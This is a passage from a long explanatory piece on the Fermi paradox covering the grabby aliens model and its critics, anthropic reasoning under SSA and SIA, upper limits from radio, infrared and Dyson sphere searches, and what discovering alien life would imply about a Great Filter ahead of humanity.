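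The power n comes from the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues use the rule that hard steps divide a planet's habitable window into roughly equal parts. If the Earth has 1.1 billion years left in a window of 5.4 billion, the rule gives 3.9 steps so far. If life took 0.4 billion years to appear and its appearance was one step, the rule gives 12.5. They take 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible. The longer habitable future that Haqq-Misra and Wolf calculated would reduce the lower estimate to between 2.4 and 3.3.

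Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale k from humanity's date in cosmic history. They assume that humanity has some chance of founding a grabby civilisation within about ten million years, and that nothing is special about when and where we live. The present is then like a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin, even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you feel you could jump, without jumping.

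Hanson and colleagues infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, most new civilisations would see huge regions that they had altered. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they reach most places soon after their light does, so few new civilisations have time to arise and see them. Hanson and colleagues find that the lack of visible altered regions counts heavily against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and they conclude that the real speed is over half the speed of light.

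### Whether humanity is early

The case for grabby aliens rests on our date as well as on the sky. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If evolution involves hard steps, long-lived planets should produce most civilisations, and should do so far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculated what share of civilisations would have appeared by now if none of them ever stopped others from arising:

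| Hard steps on each planet | Longest time a planet stays habitable (billion years) | Share of civilisations that have appeared by now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | under 11% |
| 3 | 15 | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 | under 13% |
| 2 or more | over 1,000 | under 1% |

Someone who reasons as if they were a random member of all civilisations, past and future, should find it odd to be so early. Grabby aliens would explain this, because if they will soon occupy all the space, nobody can arise in an empty universe later. Everyone who sees an empty sky must then live at about our time.

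The deadline also means that finding ourselves in a universe that civilisations have half filled would not require fine-tuning. In this model, civilisations arise more and more often until others take their space, so a large share of them begin during the half-filled stage, whenever it comes and even if it is brief. The timescale k needs no special value, as long as grabby civilisations are common enough to fill the universe at all.

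### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, counting small ones, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of their simulated cases show how far the details vary. The ranges cover the middle half of the results:

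| | Half of light speed, n = 6 | Three quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a civilisation's start until it meets another (billion years) | 0.5–2.2 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Width of the largest altered region in its sky at the start | 8°–52° | 0°–18° |

If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of new ones would see an altered region 8 degrees wide or more, compared with half a degree for the Moon. An empty sky like ours would therefore be unusual, but not extremely so.

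The model also limits how many quiet civilisations we should expect. If each has the same small chance of giving rise to a grabby one, and n is 6, that chance must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, the chance must be below about one in ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. A galaxy with many quiet civilisations would still need a severe late filter, so Hanson and colleagues point out that people who are hopeful about humanity's future should be pessimistic about finding signals.

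The astronomer Avi Loeb took this to mean that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is less than one in 10,000. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Loeb reads the limit backwards, and that our chance could be high if nobody else has ever lived in the Milky Way.

### Objections to the grabby model

The same post quotes three criticisms from Kipping. He argues that the model assumes hard steps, which may not exist, and that our early date is more easily explained by red dwarfs not producing observers. The claim that grabby aliens travel at nearly the speed of light also looks to him like a "Get Out of Jail Free card", since it excuses the lack of any sign of them.

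The objection to hard steps matters because the number of steps determines how steeply the birth rate of civilisations rises with time. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were none, intelligence appears soon after a planet becomes fit for it, and long-lived planets no longer have such an enormous advantage. The date at which we appeared would then need less explaining. Kipping prefers this picture, in which intelligence is common but almost never leads to visible expansion. Hanson replies that such a tiny chance of expansion would be very bad news for our future, and he doubts the chance is that small because interstellar travel looks feasible.

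Kipping developed the argument about red dwarfs in *Solar Hegemony* (2025). We live in the first 0.1% of the roughly ten trillion years in which stars will shine, and we orbit a yellow star although over three quarters of stars are red dwarfs. Both facts would make sense if small stars never had observers. According to *Red dwarf stars are unlikely to host planets with advanced life* in The Brighter Side of News, Kipping's analysis favours the view that the mass below which stars have no observers is above about 0.45 times the Sun's, at two sigma.

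A cut-off at 0.45 solar masses would not be enough to explain our early date if there were several hard steps. By the approximation that Hanson and colleagues use for stellar lifetimes, a star of that mass lasts about 110 billion years. With three steps, we would still be among the earliest 10% of civilisations even if planets could stay habitable for only 15 billion years, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.87 solar masses. But planets may also become uninhabitable before their stars die. The Brighter Side of News gives 5 to 10 billion years as a plausible window for Earth-like worlds on geophysical grounds, and the version of Kipping's model that combined a mass cut-off with a ten-billion-year window did slightly better than the others. On those assumptions, with three steps, our date is only mildly unusual, so there is little need for a deadline set by aliens to explain it.

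Hanson and colleagues reply that the usual reasons for dismissing small stars assume that intelligence must arise on a planet much like the Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid many of the problems. This is a fair reason not to rule out red dwarfs, though the evidence so far about their atmospheres is not encouraging. A deadline also explains less well than a mass cut-off why our star is yellow, and Hanson agrees that this is modestly surprising.

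The complaint about speed is partly right, because an empty sky can't refute an expansion speed that was chosen to fit it. Hanson replies that we would recognise a fast expansion as easily as a slow one once we saw it, and that engineers will learn much sooner how fast probes can go. If dust or some other obstacle kept all probes below a tenth of light speed, the existence of visible grabby civilisations would be very hard to reconcile with our seeing none. Loeb objects that faster expansion would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that energy is not the problem, but they do much less to answer the objection about shielding.

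Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilds the model with a wider range of assumptions. Under SSA, Cook found a probability of about 85% that there are no grabby civilisations that we could ever affect, nearly the opposite of Hanson and colleagues' conclusion. The difference comes mainly from uncertainty about whether long-lived planets are habitable. Given that uncertainty, our early appearance can be evidence that they are not habitable, rather than evidence of a deadline. If we were certain that they could support advanced life, Cook's model would also favour grabby civilisations in our future. Hanson defended the original argument in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on Overcoming Bias.

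Under SIA, Cook is almost certain that there will be many grabby civilisations within our future reach, but for a different reason. SIA favours universes with many civilisations like ours now, and these would fill space later even if only a small share of them expanded. Our early date does not matter in the same way, because civilisations that arise later do not make our existence now any less likely.

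### A model without hard steps

Kipping set out to show how much follows without hard steps or any claim about what settled regions look like. In the 2026 model, each galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching a wave of self-spreading technology, which moves outward in all directions at a fixed speed and leaves no room for observers like us. In a universe that is not expanding, the fraction of galaxies that such waves have reached after a time T is

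f = 1 − exp(−λT − (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴)

Here λ is the launch rate per galaxy, u is the speed of the waves, and n is now the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The term λT is the expected number of launches within the galaxy, and the longer term is the expected number of waves that could have arrived from elsewhere. The volume a single wave covers grows as the cube of its age. New waves also keep starting, so the expected number of arrivals grows as the fourth power of time, which means that doubling the time multiplies it by 16.

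For the real universe, Kipping replaces the fourth-power term with an integral that allows for cosmic expansion. The calculation also needs an earliest date for launches. The cautious choice is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for evolution to proceed as slowly as it did here. Kipping finds 4.5 billion years more realistic. The last column shows how rare launches can be if their waves are to have filled half the universe by today:

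| Speed of waves | Earliest launch (billion years after the Big Bang) | Galaxies per launch |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 | 240,000 |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 | 1 million |
| Near light speed | 4.5 | 1 billion |

No single wave fills half the universe. At a tenth of light speed, even a wave from the earliest date has reached only about 3.5 million galaxies, and the average one about 700,000. Cosmic expansion does not isolate most galaxies from one another, because the waves start from points scattered everywhere. Kipping told Universe Today that expansion acts like friction on the waves, and he had expected it to isolate most galaxies (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*). Galaxies were also closer together in the past. If they had always been as far apart as they are today, filling half the universe would take about three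 times as many launches.

Raising the launch rate by a factor of ten takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full, and lowering it by a factor of ten leaves it 7% full, so the rate has to stay below a fairly sharp limit. With the earlier start and 100 billion stars per galaxy, the universe is half full at a rate of about 10^-18 per star per billion years for slow waves and 10^-21 for fast ones. Kipping's figure of about 10^-20 is roughly in the middle of that range.

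An upper limit that low is a problem only for people who expect many civilisations and think some of them would build such probes. A partly filled universe would be more of a coincidence, because the filled fraction lies between 10% and 90% only if the launch rate falls within a range of about a factor of 22. If the rate could span 20 orders of magnitude, each equally likely, the chance of it falling within that range is about 7%.

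### What our existence says about the filled fraction

Kipping notes that under SSA, we can't rule out a universe that is 99.9% full on the grounds that we would probably not exist in it. If the universe is large enough, some regions remain empty however many waves there are, and all observers like us live in those regions.

If we count observers at all times, the date at which we live is stronger evidence about how full the universe is than the fact that we exist. Suppose observers arise at a constant rate in whatever space is left, and the filled share follows the fourth-power formula. If waves had filled 99.9% of the universe by now, they would have filled half of it after 56% of the time between the start date and now. Most observers would have lived before or around then, and fewer than one in 10,000 would live as late as we do. SSA therefore counts against a nearly full universe when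 the comparison includes past observers, but only if the start date and the constant rate are roughly right.

SIA gives a different answer because it counts how many observers each launch rate would produce. Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to λ, since civilisations have to exist before any of them can launch a wave. But they can arise only in the unfilled share of space, which is e^(−kλ), where k now stands for everything in the formula except the launch rate. The number of observers is therefore proportional to

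λ × e^(−kλ)

This is greatest when kλ = 1, which makes the filled fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. It falls at lower launch rates because there are fewer civilisations, and at higher rates because there is less unfilled space for them.

With a log-uniform prior for λ, this weighting makes every filled fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. SIA therefore removes the prior's strong preference for an empty or a full universe, but it does not favour 0.63 over other values.

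The result also assumes that a fixed share of civilisations launch waves. If that share is unknown, SIA favours a small one, because many more observers can then exist before the waves remove them. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA likewise favours more quiet civilisations per grabby one in their model. In the simulated world that best fits Cook's evidence, only about 2.5% of civilisations like ours become grabby. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore take the silence partly as a warning about our own chances, not only as a sign that others are coming.

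### What astronomers could see

The clearest evidence for these models would be a large, roughly spherical region in which every galaxy looked altered, for example because a civilisation was collecting most of the galaxy's starlight. Surveys have found no such region. One that was nearby and expanding slowly would be easy to notice. If a civilisation a billion light years away had set out 1.5 billion years ago at half the speed of light, and altered galaxies as soon as it reached them, the region would now appear about 37 degrees wide, roughly 75 times the width of the Moon.

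At higher speeds there is much less time to see anything. Light from the start of an expansion at distance d arrives after a time d/c, and the probes arrive after d/v. The warning time is the difference between them. For a civilisation that starts a billion light years away, ignoring cosmic expansion:

| Speed (% of light speed) | Warning time (years) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 billion |
| 50 | 1 billion |
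| 90 | 110 million |
| 99 | 10 million |
| 99.9 | 1 million |

Any delay before the changes become visible shortens the warning further. With Olson's standard delay of 100 million years, an expansion at 99% of light speed would reach us before we saw anything. Continued silence is therefore strong evidence against slow, visible expansion, but weak evidence against fast expansion. In Cook's best-fitting world, where grabby civilisations already control about 22% of the universe and travel at 80% of light speed, the chance that light from one will first reach us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

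Hanson and colleagues also consider that the changes may be too subtle for anyone to have noticed yet. We could then no longer infer from the empty sky that grabby civilisations expand quickly, and slower ones should have left many large regions in view. Astronomers could look for the borders of these regions, which would appear as long circular arcs with slightly different galaxies on either side. Ivliev thinks that machine outposts might be even harder to detect, in which case the lack of visible frontiers is little evidence of whether anyone is expanding.

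## What searches for alien technology can rule out

A civilisation that expands fast could reach us before we noticed it, but astronomers can look for civilisations that expand more slowly or not at all. Astronomers search for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology such as radio signals or waste heat. They have found none so far, and how much this rules out depends on what each search could have detected.

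### How finding nothing becomes a limit

The limit works as it does for surveys that look for life on other planets. If astronomers examine n independent targets, such as stars, and detect nothing, the fraction f that have a civilisation satisfies, with 95% confidence and d as the probability of detecting one that is there,

f < 3/(nd)

If a search of 10,000 stars could not miss a civilisation and found none, it would limit f, the fraction of stars with a civilisation, to 3 in 10,000. If f were higher, a search of the same kind would find at least one civilisation more than 95% of the time.

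The probability d that a search detects a civilisation at a star it observes is the product of four probabilities: that the civilisation produces the kind of signal sought, that the signal is reaching us when we look, that it is strong enough and at a frequency the search covers, and that the software recognises it. If these are 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%, d is 0.0045. Finding nothing around 10,000 stars would then limit f, the fraction of stars with civilisations, to about 7%, compared with 0.03% if d were 1. With only 600 stars, the calculated limit would exceed 100%, so finding nothing would not limit f at all.

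Nobody knows how likely a civilisation is to build a given kind of transmitter, so astronomers usually publish limits on transmitters and leave readers to work out what those limits imply about civilisations. If fewer than one star in 10,000 has a certain kind of transmitter, but only one civilisation in 1,000 builds one, up to a tenth of stars could have civilisations. If no civilisation builds one, we could search every star in the galaxy and learn nothing about how many civilisations there are.

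Intermittent signals are also easy to miss. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) note in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* that a five-minute observation can catch a signal that repeats every five minutes, but catching one that repeats daily takes 288 such observations, or a full day. Astronomers have never detected the 1977 "Wow!" signal again, either because it was spurious or because they have not watched for long enough.

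### Radio and optical searches

Most radio searches look for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, which no known natural source can produce. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a search that used the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. Between 2016 and 2025, the team pointed the telescope at 151 targets, with 70,857 known stars in its beam. They detected more than 100 million narrow signals, all from human technology. Software rejected 99.5% of these automatically, for example because they came from several directions at once, and people checked the rest.

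From this, Margot concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that the search could detect. The limit assumes that the transmitter always points at us and has an effective power of at least 5 × 10^16 watts. (Effective power is the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated equally in all directions.) This minimum is about 2,300 times the effective power of the former planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which the search could have detected from up to 415 light years away.

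Even within that distance, the radar would have been detectable only if it was pointing at us. Its beam covered about one part in 20 million of the sky. If all 70,857 stars had been in range, each with an Arecibo radar that ran constantly and pointed in random directions, the expected number of detections would have been about 0.003.

A search's software can matter as much as its telescope. Margot's team added 10,000 artificial signals to their data, and their software recovered 94% of them. Their imitation of a widely used method, which averages the data over time, recovered only 5.7% of the signals whose frequency drifted fastest. A search that used this method would have to observe about 16 times as many stars to set the same limit on such signals.

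Narrowband searches would miss most modern human transmissions, which spread their power over many frequencies. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for wideband signals from stars within about 330 light years, using images that the Very Large Array in New Mexico made between 2017 and 2026. The catalogue from the first round of images had 51 radio sources that seemed to coincide with stars. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other was not at the star.

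Natural radio emission from stars weakens the limits. Croft detected radio waves from 72 of 160,000 red dwarfs, probably because of magnetic activity. Some of these detections could be transmitters, so the 3 in the formula becomes 88, and the limit is about 55 in 100,000 for transmitters above 2 × 10^18 watts. Natural emission is less of a problem for larger stars that appear to be single and magnetically quiet. Croft found a steady source near only one of about 33,000 such stars, which gives a limit of 15 in 100,000 at the same power.

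Repeated observations make intermittent transmitters easier to detect. The survey observed most stars three times, and a transmitter that is on a tenth of the time has a 27% chance of being on during at least one of three observations. Croft's limit for the most powerful transmitters is therefore only about three times weaker if they are on a tenth of the time than if they are always on.

Croft's survey could not have detected a civilisation like ours around any star. The Earth's combined radio leakage would be detectable from only about a quarter of a light year away (16,300 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun). *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports that, at lower frequencies, a powerful military-style radar would be detectable from no farther away than the outer solar system.

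Optical searches look for flashes of laser light, and the same statistics apply. Lasers can produce very narrow beams, so a sender needs less power to reach us, but we are less likely to be in the path of a beam meant for someone else.

### The cosmic haystack

Wright and colleagues estimated how much of the search space astronomers had covered. Their "cosmic haystack" has eight dimensions, including a signal's position in space, frequency, bandwidth, strength and repetition rate. They limited it to transmitters at least as powerful as Arecibo's radar, within about 33,000 light years, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz. The major radio searches up to 2018 had covered about 6 × 10^-18 of this space, which is like searching 8,000 litres of water, enough to fill a large hot tub, out of all the Earth's oceans.

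In 2010, the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search so far to examining a single drinking glass of water from Earth's oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that their estimate of the fraction searched ranged from 5 × 10^-26, if a transmitter lasts 100 years, to 1.5 × 10^-18, if it lasts three billion years.

These fractions depend heavily on the haystack's boundaries. The volume of Wright and colleagues' haystack grows as the fifth power of its radius, because more distant transmitters are fainter as well as more numerous, while the part a typical survey has searched grows only as the cube. Shrinking the radius to a tenth would therefore raise the searched fraction about a hundredfold. Much of the haystack is also empty space between stars. Wright and colleagues note that coverage is many orders of magnitude higher for continuous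 signals from nearby stars, and that if the haystack contains many detectable signals, finding one doesn't require searching all of it.

The newer surveys have barely changed the total. If we scale from an earlier survey with the same telescope, Margot's observations would add at most a few per cent, because they cover less than three square degrees of sky. Croft's survey used images of most of the sky, but it examined only the positions of known stars and could typically detect only transmitters tens of thousands of times more powerful than Arecibo's.

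An optimist in Kipping and Lewis's argument needed at least one star in 10,000 to be occupied. With the 70,857 stars in Margot's search, about one in 70,000 would be enough. But if the ratio of births to deaths has a log-uniform prior that extends down to 10^-100, the lower threshold raises the optimist's share of the probability only from 4% to about 5%.

### Waste heat from other galaxies

Even a civilisation that transmits no signals must produce heat. Nearly all the energy it uses must eventually leave as radiation, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* argued in 2014 that most of this radiation would naturally be in the mid-infrared. A civilisation that collected much of its galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

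In 2015 the project reported that none of the roughly 100,000 galaxies it had studied with data from NASA's WISE satellite seemed to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. By the formula above, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such galaxies have a civilisation that does this, provided the heat comes out at wavelengths WISE could see. If astronomers can confirm that the infrared light from all these galaxies is mainly natural, the threshold will fall from 85% to 50%. Five red spiral galaxies had colours that fit large amounts of waste heat but not rapid star formation. They deserve a closer look, though colours alone cannot show that technology is responsible.

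A threshold of 85% is so high that the survey would miss a civilisation using the entire output of a billion stars, one in every hundred in a galaxy like ours. Wright and colleagues call the limit weak, but defend publishing it with a story about the first experiment to look for neutrinos from the Sun. A reviewer compared that experiment's result to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that people who did this in prehistory would have learned something important.

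### The Dyson sphere candidates

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure, or swarm of structures, that surrounds a star and collects its light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years for partial Dyson spheres. They calculated how stars would look if a structure blocked at least 10% of their light and radiated the energy as heat at temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin. About 11,000 stars matched one of these models well. After removing stars in dusty clouds, stars with weak infrared signals and other likely false alarms, the team had seven candidates, labelled A to G, all red dwarfs.

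WISE's images are blurry, so a distant galaxy behind a star can make the star seem to glow in the infrared. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, which suggested that background galaxies had caused their apparent infrared glow. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G was the active centre of a background galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star.

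In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six candidates and three later ones, H, I and J, against older images. They found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, and marginal evidence in H and J. D, E, F and I showed no obvious sign of contamination.

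Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later part of *Project Hephaistos*, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A dusty galaxy behind each star, about one arcsecond away in the sky, accounted for the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere would have appeared as a single point with its star. Background objects therefore explain five of the ten candidates, and probably some of the others. The older images show no background object near F or I, but they also missed the galaxies behind D and E.

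Suazo and colleagues had estimated that background galaxies would affect only a minority of their candidates. They calculated that about 1.2 stars in 100,000 would have a suitable galaxy close behind them, which gives two or three among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of the longer infrared wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because the galaxies behind them added light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this too high, because many of the galaxies would have failed the search's other tests, but they think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies explain every candidate.

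False alarms also make a search's limit weaker than the number of stars searched would otherwise allow. In an earlier study of more than 100 million stars, Suazo and colleagues counted every star with excess infrared light as a possible host. Their strictest limit was therefore that fewer than about one star in 100,000 has a Dyson sphere.

Requiring astronomers to exclude natural explanations first might make them overlook a real discovery. Crawford's *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* traces this worry to Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Crawford doubts that such oversights explain the Fermi paradox, since many alien activities would be unmistakable. For D and E, Webb's images gave a positive reason to accept the natural explanation.

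### What the limits say about the Fermi paradox

The main results are:

| Technology | Where astronomers looked | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use of more than 85% of a galaxy's starlight | 100,000 galaxies | 3 in 100,000 galaxies |
| Dyson spheres | The Milky Way | 1 in 100,000 stars, at best |
| Narrowband beacons above 5 × 10^16 watts, always aimed at us | Within 20,000 light years | 6 in 100,000 stars |
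| Steady broadband transmitters above 2 × 10^18 watts | Larger, quiet stars within 330 light years | 15 in 100,000 stars |
| Radio leakage like the Earth's | Nearby stars | None |

The limit on galaxy-wide energy use is much stronger than it appears next to the other limits, because each galaxy has so many places where a civilisation could have started. Assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy, it allows no more than one civilisation using energy on that scale for every 3 × 10^15 stars, whereas Margot's limit allows one powerful beacon for every 16,000 stars. If each of the 100,000 galaxies had 1,000 civilisations at our stage, early enough for us to see what became of them, no more than about 3 in 100 million of those civilisations could have gone on to use most of their galaxy's starlight.

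This is strong evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and grow without restraint. It hardly affects proposals in which civilisations stay at home, settle only patches of a galaxy or send out quiet probes. It is also little evidence of whether civilisations die young. A search of 70,000 stars would almost certainly find nothing if only one or two civilisations exist in the galaxy at a time, as Garrett's argument about AI implies, but it would also find nothing if the galaxy had never produced any.

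Searches for alien technology cannot show where an early filter lies. They would find nothing if life almost never starts, or if life is common but complex cells almost never evolve, so finding no technology does not change the relative odds of these two explanations. Kipping and Lewis likewise note that their argument against a full galaxy is compatible with a Great Filter at any stage. To distinguish between the two explanations, astronomers need to find out how common simple life is.

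The search for alien signals has barely begun. Margot calculates that NASA spent 0.0007% of its budget on technosignature grants between 1994 and 2024, and the surveys so far could have missed millions of civilisations like ours. Wright and colleagues show that a survey of 692 stars that found nothing could not rule out one-megawatt beacons placed a light year apart throughout space, all broadcasting continuously in every direction.

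Others conclude, also correctly, that astronomers have already ruled out the most visible kinds of expansion nearby. This matters more for the Fermi paradox, because Hart and Hanson based their arguments on settlement and didn't assume that anyone would send us messages. But the infrared surveys rule out only extreme energy use, so the main evidence against a galaxy full of settlers who use less energy is still that nobody has taken over the Earth.

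### Which searches would help most

Crawford recommends expanding radio and optical searches, studying the atmospheres of distant planets, looking for large-scale engineering, and searching the solar system for artefacts. Larger signal searches alone may not be enough. In his example, if one civilisation arises each year and each lasts 1,000 years, only about one star in 100 million has a civilisation now, and the nearest is probably several thousand light years away. To have a 95% chance of detecting one, astronomers would have to search about 300 million stars without missing a signal, more than 4,000 times as many stars as Margot's team searched.

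Infrared searches would benefit most from sharper images. Zackrisson and colleagues describe space telescopes proposed for the 2030s, one of which could resolve details of one to two arcseconds at the shorter mid-infrared wavelengths. In the meantime, they suggest checking early in the analysis whether a star's apparent position differs between visible and infrared images. This check would reveal many background galaxies but not all, since it showed no evidence of contamination for candidate D.

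Future telescopes could look for signs of life and industry in planets' atmospheres. Crawford notes that a planet like the Earth might produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more, so it would be surprising to find many planets with rich biospheres but no technology. That finding would rule out the origin of life as the main improbable step, and it might point to the zoo hypothesis or a filter after complex life.

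Searches may gain the most by looking for traces of past civilisations. In Crawford's example, about one star in ten has had a civilisation at some time. If every civilisation left permanent, recognisable ruins, astronomers would need to examine only about 30 stars to have a 95% chance of finding some. Ruins probably do not last that well, however. Crawford cites work by Brian Lacki suggesting that collisions would soon grind an abandoned Dyson swarm to dust.

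But some of that dust might reach us, and Crawford considers searching lunar soil for such grains especially worthwhile. He cites Pinault and colleagues, who proposed in a 2026 paper that a single cubic metre of soil might be enough to begin limiting how many past civilisations there could have been in the galaxy.

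## What alien life would tell us about our own future

Hanson argued in 1998 that discovering life elsewhere, which most people would welcome, would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the harder our future would be. In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom applied this argument to Mars and hoped the search for life there would find nothing: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." He wrote that fossil bacteria would be a bad omen and the skeleton of a small mammal a much worse one, since either would be evidence of a danger we already faced.

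### Updating on a second origin of life

Suppose a single Great Filter explains why we see no alien civilizations, and it is equally likely to lie at the origin of life, between simple life and us, or ahead of us. If biologists then found microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, the origin of life would almost certainly not be the filter, because such an improbable step would be unlikely to happen twice around one star. The discovery wouldn't favour either of the remaining places over the other, so the probability that the filter lies ahead would rise from one third to about one half.

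More advanced life would rule out more of the past. The table divides the steps between simple life and us into two equally likely halves:

| Discovery | Filter at the origin of life | Between simple and complex life | Between complex life and us | Ahead of us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Independent microbes | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Independent complex life | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
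| Independent civilisation at our stage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Martian microbes related to us | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| No life on Mars | 38% | 15% | 15% | 31% |

The last row assumes that, if life starts easily, we would have a 20% chance of finding it on Mars. Failing to find it is therefore only mildly good news.

Martian microbes that shared our ancestry would not count as a second origin of life. If tests left an even chance that the microbes were related to us, the probability of a late filter would be about 42%. Related life around other stars would be more worrying. As Hanson notes, a single origin could have seeded many planets, so later steps would have had many more places to happen. More of the filter would therefore have to come after the origin of life.

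Finding extinct life can be less alarming than finding living life. Verendel and Häggström write r for the chance that life starts on a planet and s for the chance that it then gets as far as humanity, so the chance of finding simple life that died out is r(1 − s). Suppose s is close to zero if the filter lies between simple life and us, and one half if it lies ahead of us. Finding an extinct biosphere on a distant planet would then leave the probability of a late filter at one third. This reasoning does not make extinct life on Mars less alarming, because we already knew that Mars had produced no civilisation.

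### Signals and ruins

Hanson adds that the nearer the source of an alien signal is, the worse the news for our own future. If the nearest civilisation is 100 light years away, a galaxy 100,000 light years wide and 1,000 thick should contain about two million of them. If it is 1,000 light years away, there should be only a few thousand, so a late filter would have to stop fewer of them.

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, seem to disagree, since they would celebrate discovering widespread technology. They have in mind civilisations that have made their energy use sustainable and lasted. Wilman and colleagues think such a discovery could encourage people trying to solve global problems such as climate change. But the Great Filter stops expansion, which need not mean extinction. A million-year-old civilisation that had never left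 its own star would be good evidence that we can survive, but it would discourage anyone who hopes we will settle the galaxy.

Finding the ruins of an alien civilisation would rule out an early filter as firmly as finding a living one would. It would also suggest that the late filter destroys civilisations rather than merely keeping them at home. If we had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and we are ten times as likely to find ruins if the filter destroys civilisations, then finding ruins would raise the probability that it does to 91%.

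### What the calculation assumes

There may be no single dominant filter. Bostrom accepts that there could be one filter behind us and another ahead. Suppose there are seven steps, six of them behind us, and each lets through one case in 1,000. Together they would be enough to leave the observable universe empty. If the origin of life then turns out to be easy, and the other six steps make up the difference equally, each must let through only about one case in 3,200. Our chance of passing the step ahead would be about a third of the earlier figure, which was already bleak.

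The equal starting weights also matter. Someone might give a 66% chance that the filter is the origin of life, 33% that it lies between simple life and us, and 1% that it lies ahead of us. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth should raise that 1% only to 3%. Anyone already convinced that complex cells were a very rare accident would therefore have little reason to worry more about our future if we found Martian bacteria.

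Verendel and Häggström tested whether the argument depends on treating the steps as independent. They wrote q for the chance that a civilisation at our stage becomes visible across the universe. They gave r, s and q independent priors, first uniform and then log-uniform down to 10^-100. In both cases, finding simple life lowered the expected value of q, and finding a human-level civilisation lowered it much more.

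Verendel and Häggström then supposed that some universes favour complexity at every level and others are sterile at every level, so that r, s and q are always equal. Under this prior, finding alien life raises the expected value of q, because it suggests that we live in a universe that favours complexity. They consider this prior too extreme, but show that a less rigid version can give the same result.

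Even if correlation reverses the direction of the update, our prospects of expansion remain very poor, because the product of the three chances must still be tiny to explain the silence. With 10^22 planets, the expected value of q rises from about 2 in 10 billion to about 2 in 100 million.

Other civilisations may also have expanded quietly or left our region alone, in which case the silence doesn't mean that expansion fails. If we add this as a fourth possibility and give each of the four a 25% probability, finding a second origin of life raises the probability of a late filter from 25% to 33%, and finding a living civilisation raises it only to 50%. Bostrom thinks it unlikely that many civilisations are hiding. Travel between the stars may also be practically impossible. Hanson points out that we would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

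Finding plenty of life but no technology would not settle whether the filter is behind us or ahead of us. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagine one telescope finding life on all of 60 planets and another finding technology on none of them. This would limit the share of inhabited planets with detectable technology to about 5%. They conclude that the filter would be near us, either in our recent past or in our immediate future. If civilisations last only a few centuries, far fewer than 5% of inhabited planets would have one at any given time, so the result would fit a late filter about as well as one just before humanity.

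### Grace's argument for a late filter

Katja Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that we should expect a late filter even without finding alien life. The argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with many observers like us. A late filter stops civilisations only after they reach our stage, so it allows more observers like us than an early filter does, and SIA therefore favours it.

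Suppose that in some region of space, one civilisation would reach our stage if the filter is early, and a million would if it is late. If we start out 99% sure that the filter is early, the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the odds of a late filter by a million, making us 99.99% sure that it is late. Finding microbes on Mars should barely change the view of someone who accepts this reasoning, because they already expected life to be common.

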